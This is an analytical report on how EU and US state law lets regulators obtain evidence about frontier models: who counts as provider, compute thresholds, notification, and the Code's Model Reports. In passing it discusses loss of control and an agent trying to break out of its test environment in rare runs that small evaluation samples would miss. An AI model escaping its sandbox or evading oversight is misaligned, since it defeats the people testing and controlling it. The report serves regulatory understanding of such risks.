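# Information access for assessing systemic risk from closed and open-weight frontier models

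## Systemic risk, providers and forms of model release

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, and other companies can build it into their own products. How much a regulator can learn about such a model's dangers depends heavily on how the model was released. When a company offers a closed model through a website or a programming interface, a regulator can send it questions and read the answers, but the company keeps the weights, which are the numbers set during training that produce the model's behaviour. When a company publishes the weights, a regulator can download them, run the model on its own computers and retrain it. But the download doesn't include a record of the training or logs of what other people do with their copies.

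The company behind a closed model has the model's training record and usage logs, and a regulator with the right legal powers can request them. An open-weight model's training record also exists, though the company legally responsible for the model may not have it. No one has complete usage logs for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them privately. Companies that publish weights often run a paid service too, but its logs cover only their own customers.

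The European Union regulates these models through its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies concerned. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package of simplifications, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in a copy of the Act. The article numbers below refer to the amended text.

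### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. This applies whether the model is released as a downloadable file or a paid service. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system around it. A chatbot with its interface and filters is a system, and the duties on systemic risk apply to the underlying model.

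Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, through the companies and users who build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. In finance, the term usually means the danger that one failure spreads from bank to bank.

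The definition therefore changes as the technology advances. A model that gives biased advice on job applications may do real damage, but much weaker models can do the same, so the harm is hardly specific to frontier models. To judge whether a given capability is specific to the frontier, an assessor needs information about other companies' models as well as the developer's own files.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This matters for evidence because a tester with a copy of the weights can learn a lot about what the model can do, but much less about how often anyone will use it that way. The Act classifies models by their capabilities or by a Commission decision, with a presumption for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps).

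Article 3(65) is too broad to serve as a test plan. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 narrows it. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers who sign the Code agree to assess four specified risks in every case, along with any others they identify.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.** The model makes it considerably easier for someone to carry out an attack with such weapons or materials, or makes an attack or accident worse.
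- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

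Assessing these risks requires different kinds of evidence. A tester needs only a working copy of a model to have it attack a practice network and count the successes. Evidence that a population is being manipulated would come mainly from usage records, which are mostly unavailable to anyone for open-weight models. For loss of control, how the developer trained the model may matter as much as how it behaves in tests.

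### Developers, providers and modifiers

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, while its provider is the person or company responsible for it under the Act. Under Article 3(3), a person or company that has someone else develop a model is its provider if they place it on the market under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering it as a free download.

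The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that builds its model into its own product and puts that product on the market has also placed the model on the market, even if the model is never released separately. An exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights does not apply to models with systemic risk.

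A third party is the downstream modifier, who changes another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). Thousands of people do this with open-weight models, and treating each of them as a provider would make little sense. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines therefore treats modifiers as providers only in exceptional cases.

A provider's ability to produce evidence depends on whether it developed the model itself. If it did, it can open its training records, rerun its tests and ask the engineers who did the work. If it took the weights from elsewhere, it may have little more than what the regulator could download itself. The original developer then has the evidence that the provider must produce, but may have no duty under the Act for that model.

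### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if only the developer and its chosen partners, such as a cloud company, hold them. The term "open-weight" refers only to the availability of the weights. The licence may still forbid certain uses, and the developer may withhold the training data and code.

The AI Act defines open-source more narrowly. Under Article 53(2), the model must have a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. Article 53(2) does not require the provider to publish the full training data.

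In software, "open source" usually implies that an outsider can inspect the source code and rebuild the program from it. Model weights are closer to the finished program, and the nearest equivalent to source code would be the training data and the code that processed it. The French consultancy inno3's *Open source and AI* calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

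inno3 also warns of "open washing", where companies call a model open and restrict its use in the licence, and gives Meta's LLaMA as an example. As a complaint about marketing this is fair. As a complaint about the exemption it is weaker, because Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows use, modification and distribution, and a restrictive licence has a poor claim to meet that condition. The point about training data stands, though. A regulator with an open-source model gets the weights and a description of the architecture, but has no right under the definition itself to the material from which the developer made them.

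### The open-source exemptions

Article 53(1) sets out the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated version of 27 July 2026). The provider must write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release and deals with the authorities.

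Articles 53(2) and 54(6) relieve open-source providers of part of this.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
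| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Article 55 duties on systemic risk | No | No | Yes |

The second column shows a partial exemption, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* also notes. The developer guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) distinguishes full from partial exemptions and mentions research models as another ground for exemption. Article 2(6) entirely excludes from the Act any model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

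Legislators dropped the documentation duties because someone who can inspect and run the weights already has much of the information the documents would contain. They kept the duties on training data and copyright because publishing the weights reveals little about what data was used or whether copyright was respected.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence do not by themselves justify excusing such a model from its obligations. The recital is brief, but the rule is easy to justify. A download does not include the developer's test results or an account of how it trained the model, both of which belong in the technical documentation. Publication also does not limit what a malicious user can do with the model. If a provider discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, it can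 change or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of the weights.

An open-source provider loses the exemption when its model presents systemic risk, but an exempt provider need not write the documents that would help the AI Office decide whether the model presents such risk. Article 52(1) partly closes this gap by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the capability condition, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it, and to include the information that demonstrates this. The general duty in Article 53(3) to cooperate with the authorities also has no open-source exception, but the process usually still starts with the provider.

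### The duties in Article 55 and the Code

Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, on top of those in the table. The duties apply to both closed and open-weight models, but providers need different things to carry them out for each.

The first task is to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Access to the weights helps with this work, so a provider of someone else's open-weight model can in principle do it.

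Under the second duty, the provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. These include risks from the model's development, release and use, so a company that did not take part in development starts at a disadvantage.

The provider must also track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The provider of a closed model may discover an incident in its own logs, but if the model is open-weight, the provider may hear of the incident from the press or never hear of it.

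The fourth duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. For a closed model, this mainly means preventing theft of the weights. Once a provider has published the weights, they can no longer be protected from theft, so the duty matters mostly before release.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so providers need more detailed guidance, which for now comes from the Code. Signing it is voluntary. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is available. Providers who follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard have the same duties, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

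The Code gives its signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. A provider that complies with such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law treats it as meeting its duties as far as the standard covers them. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and bring no such presumption. The AI Office can still find that a signatory relying on the Code has broken the Act.

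The amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that the Omnibus changed only Article 56(6) in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through a formal implementing act and give it general validity across the Union. It now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board (the body of member-state representatives), and publishes the result.

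Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 instead lets providers rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which deals with authorised representatives, presumably by mistake for Article 55(2).

### When the duties apply

Providers of general-purpose models have owed these duties since 2 August 2025. Article 113 delayed Article 101, on fines for these providers, until the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, when the Commission's supervisory powers over them also took effect. Until then, a provider could be in breach without any risk of a fine from the Commission.

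Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change any of the three dates. Its postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 concern high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, which are a separate category in the Act. In October 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the duties for a model that first reached the EU market in September 2025, while the provider of a model released in spring 2025 still has ten months to comply.

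## Establishing who must answer for the model

Before the AI Office can request evidence about a model, it must know which company to ask. Under the AI Act that company is the provider, but Article 3(3) defines the role in one sentence, and several companies are often involved in the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider in common cases. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

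A regulator can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the model general-purpose?
2. Who first supplied it on the EU market?
3. Has someone else changed it so much that they are now the provider of the changed version?
4. Does the model present systemic risk, so that its provider owes the duties in Article 55?

It rarely takes long to establish whether a frontier model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's working criterion, the model's training compute (the number of arithmetical operations spent on training) must exceed 10<sup>23</sup>, and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations solely to transcribe speech meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one kind of work.

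### Who supplied the model first

The table applies the Act and the guidelines to six situations and lists the evidence that each provider is likely to have.

| Situation | Provider | Evidence it should have | Evidence it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sells access to its own closed model | The developer | Weights, training record, test results, usage logs | Records of use on partners' servers |
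| A company hires a contractor to train a model and releases it under its own name | The company that hired the contractor | Weights, its own usage logs, whatever else the contract secures | The contractor's training record |
| A developer outside the EU appoints an authorised representative | The developer | The same as an EU developer, though mostly held abroad | Depends on the form of release |
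| A developer publishes its model's weights | The developer | Weights, training record, test results, logs of any service it runs | Logs of other people's copies |
| A developer excludes the EU, and another company builds the model into a product sold there | The company that built the product | Its own tests and usage logs, and the weights if it has a copy | Training record, the developer's test results |
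| A downstream modifier makes a large enough change | The modifier, for the modified version | Data and compute used for the change, and the modified weights if it has a copy | The original training record |

The provider is the same whether a developer sells access to the model through a programming interface, puts it in a phone app, installs it on a customer's servers or uploads the files to a public repository. The European Commission does not treat the repository's operator as the provider merely because it hosts the files.

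When a company has commissioned a model, the AI Office will ask that company for evidence, even though the contractor may still have it. A sensible contract would give the company the contractor's training record. Consortia are harder because the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. Members may also each hold part of the project's records, and the coordinator may never have collected them.

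A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative before its model reaches the EU market, but the developer remains the provider. The representative holds a copy of the technical documentation, while the weights, logs and engineers can all stay abroad.

Publishing the weights doesn't change who the provider is either, but the licence can affect whether there is any technical documentation to request. The exemption from the documentation duty requires a free and open-source licence, and the European Commission reads that condition fairly strictly. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. A company that publishes weights with such a user threshold must therefore have technical documentation for the AI Office to request. Offering the model only on the provider's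 own platform, with paid advertising, counts as charging for it. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission accepts that even the provider may lack some information about the training data or find it disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must disclose and justify these gaps in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content.

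### When the developer has excluded the EU

Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is, and it treats the developer as the provider even if the developer has never dealt with a European customer.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its integration into AI systems intended for the EU market. If it does, the company in Singapore becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own product.

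The wording leaves some cases unclear. A licence might bar European companies from using a model directly but allow people in Europe to use products that contain it. That would probably not be enough, because the exclusion has to cover integration into such products. The Commission does not specify whether a licence that excludes the EU entirely is sufficient when anyone in Europe can still download the files, or whether the developer must also block downloads. Its examples also do not cover someone who re-uploads an excluded model for European users without building it into anything.

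This is the worst of the six situations for a regulator seeking evidence, because the developer keeps the training record but has no duties for the model. A new provider that accesses the model through the developer's API doesn't have the weights either.

The rule still ensures that someone is responsible for the model when its developer disclaims the EU market in its licence but other companies sell products based on it there. It also gives a company that knows it will become the provider a reason to ask the developer for documents before building anything, or to choose a different model.

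### Downstream modifiers and the one-third rule

Someone who changes another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Applying that test directly would require a modifier to evaluate both versions thoroughly just to find out whether it had any duties. The European Commission therefore uses compute as an indicative criterion, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

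For a model trained with 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations, the line is

5×10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67×10<sup>25</sup>.

A modifier would need about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, running for 39 days to reach the threshold. This estimate assumes, as the Commission does in one of its worked examples, that each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and that training runs at half that speed. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

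The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would cover fairly light changes to large models but miss heavy changes to small ones.

Modifiers often don't know the original figure, because the developer has not published it. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold. For an original with systemic risk, that gives

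10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3×10<sup>24</sup>.

For any other general-purpose model, the line falls to about 3.3×10<sup>22</sup>, a third of 10<sup>23</sup>.

The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose a modifier spends 5×10<sup>24</sup> operations on the model above, a tenth of the original compute. If the modifier knows the original figure, it is well below the one-third threshold. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, it has exceeded the substitute threshold of 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> and is a provider with systemic-risk duties. The original developer can prevent this difference in obligations by publishing the model's training compute, but the one-third rule gives it no particular reason to do so.

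A modifier that becomes a provider need only cover the modification in its technical documentation, and the data it added in its copyright policy and training summary. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider, in its own risk assessment, couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. By implication, smaller changes are foreseeable, and a provider that publishes weights should expect people to fine-tune them.

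Compute is a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most for safety. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute, yet it may change the risk more than months of further training on legal documents. Because the compute criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a modifier has significantly changed the model's systemic risk. It is unclear whether it would pursue an individual who did this to a downloaded model. A series of modifiers could also each stay below the one-third threshold while their combined changes far exceed it, and the guidelines contain no rule for adding them together.

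With closed models, it may be unclear who made the modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface. The customer supplies the data, while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer is the modifier. If it is the provider, the party responsible for the modified model also holds the evidence about it.

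The original provider remains responsible for a model when it trains the model further or has someone else do so on its behalf. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. Changes the provider makes after that, including updates after release, do not create a new model.

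According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July 2026 amendments clarify what the original provider of a high-risk AI system must do when someone else becomes its provider, for example by substantially modifying it. The original provider must supply the technical documentation needed to assess the system's conformity, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The guidelines on general-purpose models give a modifier no comparable claim on the original developer, although a modifier would need much the same material.

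### Estimating the compute

The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust that threshold by delegated act. It was reportedly under review in August 2026.

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. A developer with records of its hardware can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved:

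*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

With the H100 figures above, 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in just over 23 days. A regulator can check an estimate like this against the developer's hardware records, but not against the weights.

The other method starts from the model's design. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the European Commission gives the approximation

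*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these, *P* should be the number of these active parameters, because the total would overstate the compute, perhaps several times over. The Commission's formula uses total parameters because it describes dense models, but its general method is to count the operations performed, which in a mixture-of-experts model depend on the active parameters.

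Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. Each training token therefore costs about 6 × 49 billion = 2.94×10<sup>11</sup> operations, and the model crosses the threshold at

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (2.94×10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.4×10<sup>13</sup> tokens,

or about 34 trillion. That is a realistic amount of data. Among the small models that the Commission uses as unnamed examples, one was trained on 18 trillion tokens and two on 36 trillion. With 18 trillion tokens, a model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 5.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall well short of the threshold. With 36 trillion, it would need about 1.06×10<sup>25</sup> and just exceed it.

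Someone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and see how the model uses them, but the files don't record how many tokens the developer trained it on. Without that number, public weights don't settle the legal question. An outsider can guess the training compute from the model's performance, but models trained with the same compute can differ considerably in ability.

Even the developer's figure may not be exact. The European Commission expects an estimate to be accurate to within 30%, and wants the provider to document its method and assumptions. For a model with 49 billion active parameters trained on between about 26 and 49 trillion tokens, a 30% error could put the true figure on either side of the threshold. In practice, whether a provider must notify the Commission depends on its own best estimate, so its calculation is worth checking when the result is near the threshold.

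#### What later training adds

The formula usually gives only pre-training compute, but the threshold applies to the cumulative total, which includes compute used for anything the provider does before release to improve the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning counts, and so does reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the better ones.

Generating training data can add a lot to a model's compute total. If a developer uses a model to write 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute spent on all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The same reasoning seems to cover answers that a model generates and discards during reinforcement learning.

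Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This takes about 8.8×10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer then has the model generate new text, trains it on a tenth of that text and discards the rest. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. The total passes the threshold once the model has generated about nine trillion tokens. An assessor cannot learn anything about the discarded text from the finished weights.

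The Commission does not require other computing to be counted, even if it helped. It leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that would normally require much more compute than its official total.

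Compute already spent on someone else's weights does count. A developer that starts from an existing model must add the original training compute to its own. This interacts oddly with the one-third rule. Suppose the original took 8×10<sup>24</sup> operations, so that one third is about 2.7×10<sup>24</sup>:

- A modifier that adds 3×10<sup>24</sup> becomes a provider, and the total of 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> brings the model within the presumption of systemic risk.
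- A modifier that adds 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> produces a model with a total of 1.05×10<sup>25</sup>, also above the threshold, but isn't a provider under the indicative criterion.

In the second case, the modified model has enough compute to trigger the presumption but may have no provider to notify the Commission. The Commission could still apply the underlying test and argue that the change was significant.

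A company that becomes the provider because the developer excluded the EU may have an even harder time. It needs to know whether the original model exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the Commission's substitute figures for unknown compute only help a modifier decide whether it is a provider.

### Notification and designation

A developer usually knows early that its model will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve computing capacity in advance. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to submit a notification. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. This may be the first technical information that any public authority receives about a closed model.

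A provider can argue in its notification that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It should include benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of training examples, how the provider selected its data and the tools the model can use. A provider trying to avoid the duties can therefore give the AI Office information that the Office would otherwise have to request. If the weights are already public, the AI Office can also run the model to check the claimed results.

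The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider whose model was trained with just over 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have a reasonable case for exemption if the leading models are now far more capable, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A model that could help someone make a weapon still presents that risk even if it has been trained to refuse, but the provider can rely on the refusals later, when it shows how it has reduced the risk.

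The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is informed. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business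 users in the Union.

Designation is the obvious remedy for a distilled model that is more capable than its compute would suggest. If the model's weights are public, the Commission can gather much of the evidence on its capabilities without the provider's help. But its reach is harder to establish than that of a closed model, whose provider has exact user numbers.

The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the duties run from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

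### Laws that put the duties on developers

Several American states have avoided much of this by making the company that trained the model responsible. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The law places heavier duties on large developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

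A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state has no general right to examine the weights or test the model.

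The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on developers.

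California's approach helps regulators because the company with the duty also has the training record. A developer cannot pass its California duties to another company by excluding a market in its licence, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't take on those duties unless its own training exceeds the threshold. But if the developer is too small for the heavier duties, or is abroad and ignores the law, the company selling the model in California does not have to answer in its place. In those cases the EU would have a provider to pursue, though that provider might have little evidence.

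In California, a developer's duties don't depend on whether the model's weights are public. Making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights owes the same reports as one that sells access. However, the incident reports from the developer that publishes weights are likely to be less complete.

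## Requesting documents and model access from the provider

Once the AI Office knows who the provider is, it can start with the documents the provider already has to send. If questions remain, it can hold talks with the provider, demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act, or demand access to the model under Article 92 and have it tested.

### What arrives without a request

The Article 52 notification usually comes first, often before the model exists. Providers must submit it whether or not they have signed the Code, but it deals mainly with compute and capabilities and needn't cover safeguards.

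Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise the AI Office two longer documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. It explains when the company tests a model during training, which capability levels ("risk tiers") it watches for, and which safeguards each tier would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the regulator some warning.

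A signatory must approve its Framework internally within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. The notification is due within two weeks of the provider calculating that a training run will cross the threshold, so the AI Office should have the Framework no later than about seven weeks after that calculation. A large run may still be under way at that point.

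The other document is the Model Report, which deals with a particular model and contains most of the evidence.

| Part of the Model Report | Main contents | Also in an interim report? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Outline of the architecture, training method and data; capabilities; expected uses; released versions; the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt (standing instructions) | No |
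| Reasons for proceeding | Why the provider finds the risks acceptable, and with what safety margin; conditions under which that reasoning would fail; how it took the decision | Yes |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | Risk estimates, evaluation results and methods, random samples, testers' access, safety and security measures, development plans for the next six months | No |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator | No |
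| Changes to the wider risk landscape | Findings that matter beyond this model, such as a much more efficient way of training | Yes |

Along with its evaluation results, the provider must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, meaning the technical work it did to bring out the most the model can do. It must also give a human baseline where one exists. Finally, it must compare the fully elicited model's risk to the model's risk with safeguards in place, so the AI Office can see how much of the safety case depends on the safeguards.

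#### The random samples

The provider must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a long task, a sample may be a trajectory, the record of everything the model did. A model can get the same failing score on a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because it refused or because the test software crashed, and the samples let a reader check which of these happened.

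Five samples are enough to spot a common problem, but they will usually miss a rare one. If something happens in a share *p* of all runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Five samples give a 41% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs, but only about a 5% chance of seeing one that appears in 1% of runs. Raising the latter chance to 95% would take roughly 300 samples. An agent that tries to break out of its test environment once in a hundred runs would be a serious finding, and the minimum five samples would probably not include it.

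Under the Code, the provider must include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. But the provider decides which trajectories are informative, and the chapter doesn't specify how it should draw the random ones. If the AI Office suspected that the provider had picked trajectories selectively, it would need the complete set of runs to draw its own sample.

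#### What the testers had to work with

The Model Report must also describe the access and resources the provider gave its own test teams and independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. Under the Code, both should have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

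These details affect how much a reassuring result is worth. If an outside team spent a month with a helpful-only version and found no dangerous capability, that is fairly good evidence. The same finding from a team that had three days with the public chatbot is much weaker, though a press release might describe both in the same way. The provider can have the evaluators send this information straight to the AI Office, so the Office doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

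The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. For example, a company that tested its model on classified nuclear material might have to leave out those results. The public gets less information, because Signatories publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

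#### Deadlines

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The chapter doesn't require the signatory to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report before releasing the model.

If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may also take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report, provided that it supplies an interim report without delay. As the table shows, the interim report contains the provider's argument that the risks are acceptable but not the evaluation results behind it.

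This is tolerable for a closed model, which the provider can still withdraw, but thousands of copies of an open-weight model may be circulating before the AI Office sees any test results. The Code sets the same deadline for both, although an early report is much more useful to the AI Office when the model is open-weight.

After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has caused a serious incident. When the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It then has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office the updated report, so the change may already be in use when the report arrives.

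Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if they have shown that the model is as safe as an accepted reference model for every identified risk.

Some information stays with the signatory until the AI Office asks for it. The Model Report needs only a high-level description of the architecture, for instance, but the signatory must keep a detailed one ready, along with detailed records of its evaluations and safeguards. It must keep these for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions, though it can wait for a request before compiling them.

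#### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that hasn't signed doesn't have to give the AI Office a Framework or a Model Report.

The company still has the duties that the Act itself imposes, but it has no fixed deadline for explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release, and it does not have to attach random samples or plans for the next six months. The AI Office has to ask for this material, and the company may never have written it down in that form.

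The difference matters most for an open-weight model from a non-signatory, because the weights may have been public for weeks by the time the AI Office has drafted a request and received an answer.

### Talks and binding requests

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission could ask providers for information and access but could not compel them to comply. When it wanted to examine the hacking abilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it therefore depended on what each company was willing to share. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to one of its cyber models, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access.

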